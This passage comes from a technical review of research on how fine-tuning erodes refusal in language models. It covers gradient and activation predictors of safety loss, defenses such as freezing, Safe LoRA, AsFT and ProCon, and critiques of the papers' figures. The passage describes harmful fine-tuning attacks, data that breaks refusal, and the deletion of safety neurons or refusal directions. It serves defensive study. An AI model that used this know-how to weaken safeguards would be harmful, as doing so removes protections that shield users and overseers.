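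$$(\nabla g)\,g \approx \frac{g(\theta^*+hg)-g(\theta^*)}{h}$$

for a small $h$. Projecting the result onto the sensitive subspace would still take some work, but less than the paper implies.

Other researchers have predicted safety loss from gradients at the start of training, with mixed results. Guo and colleagues selected the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients were least similar to those of harmful data. Training on them still raised the ASR of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. With a second selection method and a model that had received extra safety training, the examples selected as safest did more damage than random ones (70.6% compared with 63.4%). Initial gradients therefore predict some of the risk but leave much of it unpredicted. This would happen if the training path bent away from its initial direction, or if nearly all instruction data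 shared a harmful effect.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, did better by comparing each example with two directions in weight space. They trained one copy of a model toward safety with DPO and another on harmful answers, and used the resulting weight changes as the safety and danger directions. To compute an example's risk score, they measured how much a single training step on it points in the danger direction, subtracted how much it points in the safety direction, and summed the differences over all the weight matrices.

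They then trained separate models on five groups of 1,000 examples, ordered from highest to lowest risk. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the Dolly instruction dataset, the resulting models had ASRs of 79.8%, 57.3%, 37.5%, 5.3% and 4.7%. The scores ranked the groups correctly in 10 of 12 settings, while an earlier gradient method did so in one of six. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model also ranked the groups correctly for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

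This is the best evidence that weight changes can predict safety loss, and it comes from LoRA training, where the Overlap Score failed. However, the prediction requires the reference training runs and a careful choice of the weights at which to compute the gradients. With a less suitable choice, the ASR for the riskiest group in one Qwen experiment was 38.4% instead of 71.3%, so the score picked out the dangerous examples less well.

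*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) scaled a simpler method to 939,343 examples. It compared each example's gradient with the gradients of unsafe responses, using only the last four layers, and removed the 20% that matched most closely. Models trained on the rest were up to 22% less vulnerable to adversarial suffixes. The method leaves out a curvature correction that related methods use to estimate an example's influence. The result shows that a first-order signal can be useful, though much of the vulnerability remains. It doesn't show that the coupling in Springer's theory is unimportant, because the curvature correction is not that coupling.

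### Has anyone measured the fourth power?

Springer and colleagues measured harmfulness only once, at the end of each training run, so their data don't show how safety loss grows during training. Testing the fourth-power law would require saving the model at many points early in training and plotting safety loss against training time on logarithmic axes. The slope should be about 4 under the fourth-power law and about 2 under direct overlap with the sensitive subspace.

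The closest data come from Wang and colleagues, who tracked weights and safety together while fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples. At first the weights moved quickly in the danger direction, from 0 to about 6 on the researchers' scale, while a safety score fell only from 5 to 4. Then the movement slowed, and the safety score dropped below 1. Safety declined after a similar delay in Llama-2-7b-Chat, but more evenly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when they trained it on Alpaca.

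A slow decline in safety followed by a collapse roughly fits a fourth-power curve. The movement of the weights fits the theory less well, because the theory predicts that drift starts slowly and accelerates, but here it was fastest at the beginning. The pattern looks more like direct overlap followed by a sharp drop at the edge of a safety basin. These results don't refute the theory, because the danger direction isn't the sensitive subspace of the Fisher matrix, and Wang and colleagues did not fit an exponent. *RefusalGuard* instead tracks the loss of refusal through changes in the activations.

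### Does a sparser safety region mean a more fragile model?

Wei and colleagues had proposed a simpler predictor. They suggested that when a model's safety depends on a very small share of its weights, that sparsity might indicate how brittle the safety is. The Fisher measurements by Guo and colleagues loosely fit this idea, since refusal had the more concentrated curvature and degraded more under fine-tuning. But this evidence compares two behaviors measured on different scales, and it can't establish that models with more concentrated safety lose more of it.

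Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, deliberately changed the sparsity. They identified the MLP neurons most important for refusal, switched them off a few at a time during safety training so that other parts of the model had to take over, and restored them at the end. An attack that searches for safety neurons and deletes them scored 0.81 out of 1 against the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct but only 0.11 against the retrained model, even though it searched for new neurons in the retrained model. The score for removing the refusal direction from the activations also fell, from 0.75 to 0.05.

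Spreading safety over more of the network therefore seems to protect it from deletion. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko excluded adversarial fine-tuning from their study, so Wei and colleagues' proposal remains untested on fine-tuning, the case that matters most for prediction. A model with many redundant routes to refusal could survive the loss of any one of them and still lose them all to an update that raises the probability of complying in every context. Fine-tuning the untreated and treated versions of the study's four models on the same harmless data would test this with fairly little compute.

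## Predicting safety loss from changes in the activations

Calculating the Overlap Score requires the change in a model's weights, and the score missed some of the harmless-looking data that did the most damage. A developer can also run the model on the same harmful prompts at every checkpoint and check whether they still produce the pattern in the activations that led to refusal. Other activation methods score the training data before training begins.

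### Following the refusal cone

*RefusalGuard* (2026) defines four measures, all based on a refusal cone found in the original model. The cone's $k$ perpendicular directions are the columns of a matrix $B_0$, so a harmful prompt with activation $h$ has coordinates $z = B_0^{\top}h$ along them.

The projected magnitude is the length $\|z\|$. Alignment is the cosine between $h$ and its projection onto the space the cone spans, which simplifies to $\|z\|/\|h\|$. If the cone spans the first two of three axes, the activation $(3,4,12)$ has a projected magnitude of 5 and an alignment of 5/13, or about 0.38.

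To measure rotation, the researchers find a new cone $B_t$ in the partly trained model and compute

$$\mathrm{Drift} = 1-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos\theta_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between the $i$-th best-matched pair of directions from the two spaces. The result is 0 if the spaces coincide and 1 if they are perpendicular. The last measure, interference, is the share of the task's pull on the activation that lies in the original cone's space,

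$$\mathrm{Interference} = \frac{\|B_0B_0^{\top}\Delta h\|}{\|\Delta h\|},$$

where $\Delta h$ is the change in the activation that would lower the fine-tuning loss fastest. Training can't usually move an activation freely in that direction, so this is only a rough guide to what a training step does.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10 synthetic harmful examples, and all four measures worsened as the attack success rate (ASR) rose. Their appendix gives values for standard fine-tuning of this model.

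| Training step | Alignment | Projected magnitude | Rotation | Interference | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 11% |
| 200 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 17% |
| 400 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 23% |
| 700 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 41% |

A rotation of 0.31 would result if every direction in the cone turned by about 46 degrees. The first two measures carry nearly the same information. They differ only by the length of $h$, and their ratio stays between 1.07 and 1.10 throughout the run.

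Both measures are also unaffected by sign, like the overlap measure of Ponkshe and colleagues. A harmful prompt could therefore in principle cross from the refusing side to the complying side and still have the same score.

The paper also reports that harmful activations became less evenly spread over the cone's four directions. The largest share for each prompt, whichever direction it fell on, rose from 0.31 to 0.53 on average, while the entropy, which is highest when the shares are equal, fell from 1.384 to 1.252. These figures can't all be right, because with four directions and an average largest share of 0.53, the average entropy can be at most 1.21. The general trend may still hold, but the geometric details are unreliable.

 

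### Do the measures move first?

A measure can give early warning only if it changes before the behavior does. By step 100, alignment, magnitude and rotation had each undergone a little over a fifth of their eventual change, interference 18% and the ASR 12%. By step 400, the activation measures were at 56% to 66% and the ASR at 47%. The activations were therefore slightly ahead in relative terms, but the ASR had already risen by the first checkpoint, so the data show no period in which only the activations had changed.

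The first checkpoint also comes late. Qi and colleagues needed only five weight updates to break refusal in Llama-2-7b-Chat, and a run measured every hundred steps or more would miss a warning that came only a few updates early. The model's outputs might also provide such a small early warning. The ASR counts only unsafe responses, whereas the refusal margin, which is how far refusing tokens score above complying ones, can shrink while the model still refuses. An activation measure would have to predict safety loss better than that margin does to justify the extra work.

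### A defense built on the cone

*RefusalGuard* also uses the cone to constrain training. It freezes the model's weights and trains small edits to the activations at chosen layers. If an edit changes an activation from $h$ to $\tilde h$, the training loss gains a penalty,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\big\|B_0B_0^{\top}(\tilde h-h)\big\|^2,$$

averaged over the training data and summed over the edited layers. The edits can still move activations in every other direction. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on the 10 harmful examples. Circuit Breaker and RepBend are earlier defenses that also reshape activations.

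| Method | ASR on AdvBench | Responses rated most harmful | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 70.5% | 67% | 76.0% |
| Circuit Breaker | 23.0% | 34% | 73.0% |
| RepBend | 12.0% | 28% | 70.5% |
| RefusalGuard | 0.9% | 21% | 67.0% |

The second and third columns give quite different results. The paper counts more than 99% of RefusalGuard's responses as refusals, yet gives 21% of them the highest or nearly the highest harmfulness rating. Some responses may open with a refusal and then help anyway, or one of the two judges may be wrong. The defense cut the rate of severely harmful responses by about two thirds, which is useful but far from the near-total protection that the ASR implies.

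The loss was smaller with harmless training data. After training on school mathematics, the ASR on three benchmarks was 34% to 39% with LoRA and 3.5% to 5% with RefusalGuard. Mathematics accuracy was 81.0% with LoRA and 79.3% with RefusalGuard.

The defense gives some causal evidence for the measures. As the researchers raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.5, final alignment rose from 0.63 to 0.89 and the ASR fell from 41% to 7%. Penalizing a random space of the same size would show how much of this benefit comes from the cone and how much from restricting the edits in general.

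### Safety neurons under reasoning training

*When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tracked individual neurons while models learned mathematics. Across eight models, training on school mathematics problems with written reasoning raised the share of harmful answers by about five percentage points on average. Training on the same problems with the reasoning replaced by a copying task had almost no effect, so exposure to mathematical text was not the cause.

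To find safety-critical neurons, they paired each harmful request with a reworded version that the model refused, and kept the MLP neurons whose activations rose most with refusal across all the pairs. Setting these neurons to zero raised the share of harmful answers by 13.3 points on average, while zeroing random neurons lowered it by 2.2 points. Zeroing the selected neurons also cut mathematics accuracy by 18.2 points, compared with 7.3 for random neurons, so they matter for mathematics as well as safety.

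Yan and colleagues suspected that the two abilities compete for these neurons. Their Reciprocal Activation Shift (RAS) combines $\delta_s$, the average shrinkage of activations on harmful requests, with $\delta_m$, the average growth on mathematics problems:

$$\mathrm{RAS} = \frac{2\,\delta_s\,\delta_m}{\delta_s+\delta_m}.$$

This harmonic mean is high only when both shifts are large. Shifts of 2 and 2 give 2, whereas shifts of 4 and 0.5 give 0.89.

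Over eight checkpoints of Qwen3-4B, the correlation between RAS and the rise in harmful answers was 0.89, the highest of the four models tested. The lowest was 0.30, in Phi3.5-Mini. The average over the four models was 0.65, compared with 0.23 for a measure of how far the model's output probabilities had moved and 0.06 for RAS on random neurons.

These correlations are weaker evidence of prediction than they look. Checkpoints from one run aren't independent, and any quantity that grows steadily during training will correlate with harm if harm also grows. Growth on mathematics problems, one part of RAS, had an average correlation of 0.54 by itself, while shrinkage on harmful requests, the part that should reflect lost safety, had only 0.08, so much of the signal may reflect how far training had progressed. Yan and colleagues also measured activations and behavior at the same checkpoints, so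 they did not test whether RAS predicts later harm.

### When harmful and harmless prompts merge

Guard models are language models that developers train to classify requests as harmful or harmless before another model sees them. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, in *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), fine-tuned three of them on 2,000 Alpaca examples. They then measured how well the final layer separated harmful from harmless prompts, using

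$$\mathrm{FS} = \frac{\|\mu_h-\mu_b\|}{\sigma_h+\sigma_b},$$

where $\mu_h$ and $\mu_b$ are the average activations for the harmful and harmless prompts, and $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_b$ are the average spreads around them. Despite its name, this Fisher score has nothing to do with the curvature matrix that Springer and colleagues used.

| Guard model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Separation before | Separation after |
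|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0-2B | 85% | 0% | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 5% | 15% | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 0.97 | 1.01 |

In Granite Guardian the two clusters merged completely, and the model gave no clear refusals or clear answers. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues attribute this to specialization, suggesting that guard models may concentrate safety in a few directions, which makes them efficient but brittle. A more general breakdown could explain the result equally well, since the model's outputs had become incoherent. The paper includes no test of ordinary ability that would distinguish the two explanations.

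They conclude that the geometry of the activations predicts safety behavior more reliably than the distance the activations have moved. Their Fisher scores don't support this well. Separation and refusals fell together only in Granite Guardian. In LlamaGuard, separation fell while refusals rose, and in WildGuard, separation rose slightly while refusals nearly disappeared.

The behavioral data are also limited, since each refusal rate comes from 20 prompts. LlamaGuard's rise from 5% to 15% is a change from one refusal to three. Counting refusal phrases is also an odd way to test a classifier, and even the original LlamaGuard's responses to 18 of the 20 prompts fitted neither category. The paper recommends these measures as early warnings but reports them only before and after training.

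### Models that recognize harm and answer anyway

Ordinary chat models often still recognize harmful requests after they stop refusing them. Zhao and colleagues found this after training a model to accept harmful instructions. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later found something similar after harmless fine-tuning. They computed a harm direction from harmful and harmless prompts, and a compliance direction from harmful answers and refusals to the same requests. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fine-tuning considerably raised the compliance reading on harmful prompts. The harm reading moved only slightly toward the harmless side, and the two kinds of prompt remained clearly separate.

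Yan and colleagues found that harmful and harmless requests were easy to tell apart inside Qwen3-4B, but that training on reasoning made refusing and complying harder to distinguish. In the *RefusalGuard* experiments, a Llama model complied with 70.5% of AdvBench requests but still scored 0.89 on a measure of whether its responses showed awareness of the harm.

A developer who monitored only harm recognition would therefore have missed most of the damage in these models. The measurement to watch is the one closest to the decision, such as the refusal direction at the end of the chat template or the compliance direction during the response. Guard models are an exception because their only task is to recognize harm, so a merger of the two clusters is itself a failure.

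Developers could still use a probe to detect the surviving harm signal and reject flagged requests, regardless of how the model would have answered. They would need to recheck the probe after every round of fine-tuning, because the activations for harmful and harmless prompts can both shift while staying separate. For example, if harmful prompts score 3 on the probe and harmless ones score 0, a cutoff of 1.5 works well. If fine-tuning shifts the scores to 1 and −2, the gap is unchanged, but the old cutoff misses every harmful prompt.

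### Scoring data before training

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are activation directions for character traits such as "evil" or sycophancy. They can also flag training data likely to strengthen a trait. For a prompt $x$ with training answer $y$, the score is

$$v^{\top}\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big],$$

where $v$ is the persona vector, $a$ is the activation, and $y'$ is the answer the model would give by itself. Subtracting the model's own answer matters because training has little to teach when the two already agree. An example whose training answer reads 5 and whose own answer reads 4 scores 1. Another with readings of 3 and −1 scores 4, so it should push the model further even though its training answer looks milder.

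Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, showed how this score relates to gradient methods. If one training step of size $\eta$ on an example changes the weights, the reading along $v$ on a test prompt changes by about

$$-\eta\,v^{\top}M\,\nabla_a\mathcal{L},$$

where $\nabla_a\mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the example's loss with respect to its activation. The matrix $M$ describes how a weight change prompted by the training example carries over to the test prompt. Replacing $M$ with the identity matrix, and the negative gradient with the difference between the two answers' activations, gives the persona-vector score. The score therefore ignores differences in how well training on one prompt carries over to another, which suggests that it should do worst when the training data look unlike the test.

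Their experiments fit that expectation. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets. Half of each was harmless, and the other half contained offensive opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, or faulty mathematics. Then they removed the highest-scoring examples and trained again. On opinions and medical advice, activation scores did better than standard influence functions, a gradient method with a curvature correction. On the faulty mathematics, activation scores were less reliable, and the simplest version, which skips the model's own answer, sometimes failed entirely. A hybrid that traced gradients to the persona vector did best overall.

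The activation scores were much faster to compute than influence functions. For 1,000 examples, the simplest version took 57 seconds and the full persona-vector score took 142 seconds. Influence functions took 1,161 seconds, not counting the time to estimate the curvature.

On a real collection of assistant conversations, the simplest version worked best. Training on the 5% of examples it ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score as training on all of them, and lowered the "evil" score from 2.3 to 0.8 out of 100. Both "evil" scores are so low that the difference is weak evidence about serious harm.

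Zhang and colleagues apply the same idea to refusal, scoring each example by its shift along the compliance direction. The score builds on their finding that training on harmless examples mostly increases compliance. They report that open-ended questions with long answers damaged safety the most.

### Gradients and activations on the same data

He, Xia and Henderson (2024) made the first direct comparison of gradients and activations in *What is in Your Safe Data?* They used each to select the 100 ordinary examples most similar to harmful ones, then fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on each selection. Both selections weakened refusal far more than random examples did. Activations did slightly better on Alpaca and gradients clearly better on Dolly, so they judged gradients the more consistent signal.

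The comparison gave gradients an advantage, however, because the gradient method compared each example with refusals as well as harmful answers, while the activation method used only the harmful answers. Without the refusals, the examples that the gradient method ranked as safest did as much damage as those it ranked as most dangerous.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, used both reference points in the activation method and chose the layer where scaling the weights changed refusals most. They compared this method with two gradient methods, including the one from He and colleagues, on three models, two datasets and three safety benchmarks. Training on the data their method flagged produced the highest or tied-highest ASR in 16 of the 18 cases. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alpaca, the method took half an hour and 18.4 gigabytes of memory.

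Finding the worst examples is easier than making training safe by removing them. When Li, Li and colleagues used their method to filter code, medical and mathematics data for the two Llama models, the ASR was 0 to 6 points lower than with their random baseline. The reduction was largest for code and under one point for mathematics, which fits the weakness that Kowal and colleagues later found. The gradient method wasn't clearly better on mathematics here, so the two studies don't show which approach is more robust.

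Compute time is also becoming a weaker argument against gradients. Reddy and colleagues processed their 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 processors, using a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The resulting filter reduced vulnerability in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models and worked better than the gradient method of He and colleagues. Reddy and colleagues did not compare it with an activation method.

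Such transfer between models may be unreliable. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that gradient scores identified data that raised or lowered misalignment, but the most influential examples differed between models. The researchers could not convincingly explain why those examples were influential.

All of these comparisons concern screening data before training, and none covers monitoring during it. The table sets the main predictors side by side.

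| Predictor | Data needed | Available | Main cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | Training data, usually with harmful answers and refusals for reference | Before training | Forward and backward pass per example | Examples rated safest can still break refusal |
| Overlap Score | Safe responses and the change in the weights | During or after training | Gradients for the safe responses | Missed damaging Alpaca examples; no clear relation under LoRA |
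| Activation projection | Training data and a direction, or reference answers to compute one | Before training | Forward pass per example, sometimes a generated answer | Unreliable on faulty mathematics |
| Refusal cone | Harmful prompts and the original cone | During training | Forward passes, plus a new search to measure rotation | Ignores sign; no clear lead over ASR |
| Safety-neuron shift | Harmful prompts and task prompts | During training | Forward passes through both models | Weak correlation in some models |

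Data requirements vary within each family. The method in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) needs no safety examples because it skips training examples with unusually large gradients, which the paper's analysis links to loss of alignment.

Scores computed before training rank examples by risk but don't establish how much risk is acceptable. Guo and colleagues found that even their lowest-conflict Alpaca examples badly weakened refusal. They concluded that gradient conflict affects how severe the damage is, but that ordinary drift during fine-tuning is enough to cause it. Activation rankings have the same limitation if nearly every instruction example teaches some compliance, so developers who filter their data still need to test the trained model.

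## Protecting located structure during fine-tuning

A company that fine-tunes a model in good faith controls the training run, so it can hold chosen weights fixed, remove part of each update or add a penalty to the training loss. It has no reason to disable these protections. Much of the risk remains after filtering the data, so researchers have also tried to protect the structure behind refusal directly by constraining the weights, the activations or both.

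### The dispute over freezing

The most direct protection is to freeze the weights that a search has identified as critical for safety. Wei and colleagues found that this did little to protect Llama-2-7b-Chat, even with two thirds of the weights frozen. However, Li, Li and colleagues list four research groups that preserved safety by freezing critical weights, and object only that freezing limits how well a model adapts to new tasks.

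SPPFT, from the developers of SafeLayer, freezes the range of middle layers that SafeLayer finds and trains the rest. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) lists it alongside Wei's negative result. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, and Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, used SPPFT as a baseline for their own methods on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model.

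| Study | Training data | Unsafe, ordinary training | Unsafe, layers frozen | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng, Zhang and colleagues | Movie review sentiment | 59.9% | 32.5% | 94.6% | 93.0% |
| Peng, Zhang and colleagues | School mathematics | 52.2% | 25.6% | 70.8% | 38.3% |
| Du and colleagues | School mathematics | 51.4% | 49.0% | 32.2% | 26.4% |
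| Du and colleagues | Reasoning problems and Alpaca | 61.2% | 47.4% | 66.0% | 59.6% |
| Du and colleagues | The same, plus 100 harmful examples | 67.1% | 76.2% | 66.6% | 55.8% |

The two mathematics rows share a model, method and dataset, but freezing halved the unsafe responses in one study and barely changed them in the other. Peng, Zhang and colleagues trained all the unfrozen weights for three passes over the data, while Du and colleagues used LoRA for ten. Du and colleagues also averaged their results over plain requests and four kinds of jailbreak. The jailbreaks can't explain the whole difference, because on plain AdvBench requests the average harmfulness rating in their study was slightly higher with freezing (1.92 out of 5) than without it (1.87).

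The 70.8% accuracy in the second row is also hard to explain. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of problems, Llama 2 scored 32.2% in Du's experiment and 23.8% in *AsFT*. Both used LoRA, and *AsFT* used only 1,000 examples, but these choices probably don't account for so large a gap. This makes all the figures from Peng, Zhang and colleagues somewhat harder to trust, including those for their own method.

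Freezing lowered task accuracy in every row. A model that learns less of a new task should also drift less, so some of the safety may come from reduced learning. Freezing a random range of layers of the same length would test this. The choice of range is also uncertain, since Li, Su and colleagues found that SafeLayer's range changed depending on the prompts used to find it.

The share of weights frozen also matters. Qi, Wu and colleagues reported good protection when they froze 90%. Freezing seems to help when training is brief or when little of the model can change, but the evidence doesn't support relying on it for long training runs on varied data.

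### Alternative pathways

Wei and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning gets around frozen weights by building new routes through the rest of the network. Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, looked for those routes. They scored each weight by

$$I_i = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\big(\theta_i^{\text{ft}}-\theta_i\big)\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right|,$$

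where $\theta_i$ is its value before harmful fine-tuning, $\theta_i^{\text{ft}}$ its value afterwards, and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss on harmful answers. SNIP is the special case in which the new value is zero. When they copied the top 20% of weights from the fine-tuned model into the original one, the original became about as unsafe as the fine-tuned model.

Some weights ranked in the top 20% for harmful prompts in every language compared. In Qwen-2-7B, after harmful training in English, this shared set held roughly 9% of all weights. When the training was repeated with the shared safety weights frozen, a second search found a new shared set. Copying the first set into the original model raised its rate of harmful answers in English from 0% to 31.7%, and copying the new set raised it to 30.5%. In Chinese and Arabic, the new set did somewhat less damage than the first.

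Poppi and colleagues also cite the lack of overlap between the two sets as evidence for alternative pathways, but their formula makes overlap impossible. A frozen weight doesn't change, so its score is zero and the second search can't select it.

The effect of copying the new set is much better evidence, because it shows that weights outside the frozen set can do similar damage. It doesn't show that training built a new route, because the model may already have had several routes to refusal or compliance, as SafeSeek's two different deletions suggest. In either case, a list of the weights that are important in the original model omits some that need protection.

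### Projecting updates after training

Instead of choosing which weights may move, a developer can choose the directions in which they move. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, do this after training, without any safety data. For each layer they compute $V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}}$, the difference between the chat model and the base model, and build the matrix

$$\hat C = V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}.$$

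Safe LoRA replaces the LoRA update $\Delta W$ with $\hat C\,\Delta W$ in the layers where the two have the lowest cosine similarity. Multiplying by $\hat C$ is meant to keep only the part of the update that lies in the directions of alignment.

If $V$ is square and invertible, however, $\hat C$ is the identity matrix and the projection changes nothing. The matrices that Hsu and colleagues adapted in Llama 2 are square, and a difference between two trained matrices will usually be invertible. Yet Hsu and colleagues report that, after training on harmful data, the exact projection cut the model's harmfulness rating from 4.66 to 1.18. The formula doesn't explain this drop, though rounding error in the inverse might.

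Their main experiments use a faster version, $C = VV^{\top}/\|V\|_F$, which isn't a projection. If $V$ has strengths $\sigma_i$ along output directions $u_i$, then

$$C = \sum_i \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\|V\|_F}\,u_iu_i^{\top}.$$

With strengths of 2 and 1, the method multiplies the two parts of an update by 1.79 and 0.45. If all 4,096 strengths in a matrix were 1, it would divide the whole update by 64 without changing the update's direction. The method may therefore protect safety partly by making updates smaller.

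In one of the paper's main results, Hsu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, then applied $C$ to every adapted layer. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 95.8% to 3.0%, the same as before fine-tuning, and the model scored 6.34 out of 10 for ordinary conversation, compared with 6.31 originally. A method that nearly erased the update would produce the same numbers. Shrinking the update by the same amount without changing its direction would show whether $C$ works by changing the update's direction or only by making it smaller.

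A test that fine-tuned the model on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples gives better evidence that the method is useful, because the model also learned to summarize, a skill the method could have damaged. Changing about 11% of the layers lowered the ASR from 45.5% to 8.8%, while the summary score fell only from 50.7% to 49.8%. Llama 3 needed changes to about 35% of the layers, and its ASR fell from 20.6% to 10.3%.

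Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, independently tested Safe LoRA on four newer Llama and Qwen models and four tasks. They chose training settings by task accuracy, as a practitioner would. With these settings, Safe LoRA produced fewer harmful responses than ordinary LoRA in 11 of 16 cases and more in the other five. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics, it lowered the rate of harmful responses from 6.9% to 3.2% and reduced accuracy by less than one point. With training on science questions, it raised the rate from 3.6% to 6.7% and reduced accuracy by four points.

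Some of the largest improvements are hard to interpret. After ordinary training on multiple-choice questions, one Qwen model answered many safety questions with a single letter, and the judge marked many of these answers as unsafe. The 48.7% harm rate for that task therefore reflects incoherent answers more than dangerous help. Safe LoRA lowered it to 5.8%, probably in part by making the model write sentences again.

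### Penalizing movement during training

The *AsFT* researchers apply a constraint throughout training. They take the same difference between aligned and base weights as the alignment direction and add a penalty for leaving it,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\big\|(I-C)\,\Delta W\big\|^2,$$

where $C$ projects onto that direction. Moving along the alignment direction costs nothing.

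Their reason is that the weights can move farther in some directions than in others before safety fails. In Llama 2, they could move the weights 0.129 units along the alignment direction, but only 0.010 along the direction of a harmful update. The gap was even larger in Qwen 2 and Gemma 2. They infer that movement perpendicular to the alignment direction is dangerous. That doesn't follow, because almost every direction in weight space is nearly perpendicular to the alignment direction, including random ones, and the earlier work on safety basins found that moving a fair distance in random directions did little harm to safety.

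Their cosine measurements don't support the inference either. They describe harmful updates as unusually perpendicular to the alignment direction because the cosine between the two was about 0.0006, compared with 0.0085 for supposedly random updates. But a random direction among 7 billion weights should have a cosine of about 0.00001, and one within a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix about 0.0002. By either standard, the harmful updates are closer to the alignment direction than would be expected by chance.

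A cosine that small also means the penalty applies to almost the whole update. If the alignment direction is one long vector, more than 99.9999% of a harmful update's squared length lies outside it, so the penalty is almost the same as $\lambda\|\Delta W\|^2$, which discourages any movement away from the starting weights. If the formula applies to whole matrices instead, the penalty disappears whenever the matrix is invertible, which is the same problem Safe LoRA's formula has.

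*AsFT* also tested a penalty on movement along the alignment direction, and the rate of harmful responses stayed high. Both accounts predict this, because such a penalty would hardly affect the update. Comparing the method with a plain penalty on the update's length would be more informative.

AsFT worked well in their tests, where they trained Llama 2 on four tasks with 10% harmful data. The average share of unsafe responses was 35.5% with ordinary training, 14.5% with Safe LoRA and 6.9% with AsFT. AsFT also gave slightly higher average task performance than ordinary training. Peng, Zhang and colleagues found less protection when they trained all the weights. At a learning rate of 0.0001, 82% of responses were unsafe with AsFT and 80% with ordinary training.

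### Holding the refusal reading steady

Du and colleagues constrain the activations instead. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 on reasoning problems and Alpaca, recomputed the difference-in-means refusal direction at several checkpoints, and measured its cosine similarity to the original. The direction changed most during the first pass over the data. In the Llama models the change was larger in deeper layers, while in Qwen2 it was largest in the middle layers.

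Their method, ProCon, adds a penalty whenever the reading along the original direction changes,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{\ell,j}\big|\,\hat r_\ell^{\top}h_{\ell,j}-\hat r_\ell^{\top}h^{0}_{\ell,j}\,\big|,$$

where $h^0_{\ell,j}$ is the original model's activation at layer $\ell$ for token $j$ of the training answer. A reading that falls from 5 to 3 adds $2\alpha$ to the loss, and movement perpendicular to the direction adds nothing. RefusalGuard uses a similar penalty with a cone instead of one direction.

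A light penalty ($\alpha$ of 0.1 or 0.2) left task accuracy intact but gave limited protection, while a strong one (1 or 2) protected more but lowered task accuracy. Since most of the drift came early, Du and colleagues used the strong penalty only for a warm-up, then removed it and ran the usual ten passes. The Llama models needed about four warm-up passes and Qwen2 about sixteen. Adding 1,000 safety examples roughly halved the number of warm-up passes needed. The table gives the average ASR over two sets of plain requests and four kinds of jailbreak.

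| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | 5.7% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary | 61.2% | 71.3% | 69.1% |
| Light penalty throughout | 28.8% | 62.7% | 36.3% |
| Strong penalty during warm-up | 20.5% | 37.9% | 33.5% |
| Warm-up and safety examples | 12.9% | 9.2% | 17.6% |

Task accuracy stayed within about a point of ordinary training in the Llama models and Qwen2. The protection still worked reasonably well when Du and colleagues added 100 harmful examples to Llama 2's training data. The attack success rate was 67.1% with ordinary training, 39.8% with the warm-up, and 15.2% with both the warm-up and safety examples.

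The safety examples account for some of the improvement. On the data without harmful examples, they lowered Llama 2's ASR to 35.3% with no penalty applied. Du and colleagues did not run this comparison on the other two models, so it's unclear how much of Llama 3's drop from 37.9% to 9.2% came from the examples alone. A competing method called SWAT, which shifts more of the early learning to less safety-sensitive parts of the model, reached 11.0% on Llama 3 with the same examples.

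The examples may also help the penalty detect a loss of refusal that it would otherwise miss. Suppose harmless prompts have a reading of −1 and harmful ones a reading of 3. If training lowers the harmful reading to −1 and leaves the harmless reading unchanged, a penalty computed only on harmless data stays at zero. If harmful prompts are included, the penalty rises. Du and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on Fisher information, but this simpler one would be enough.

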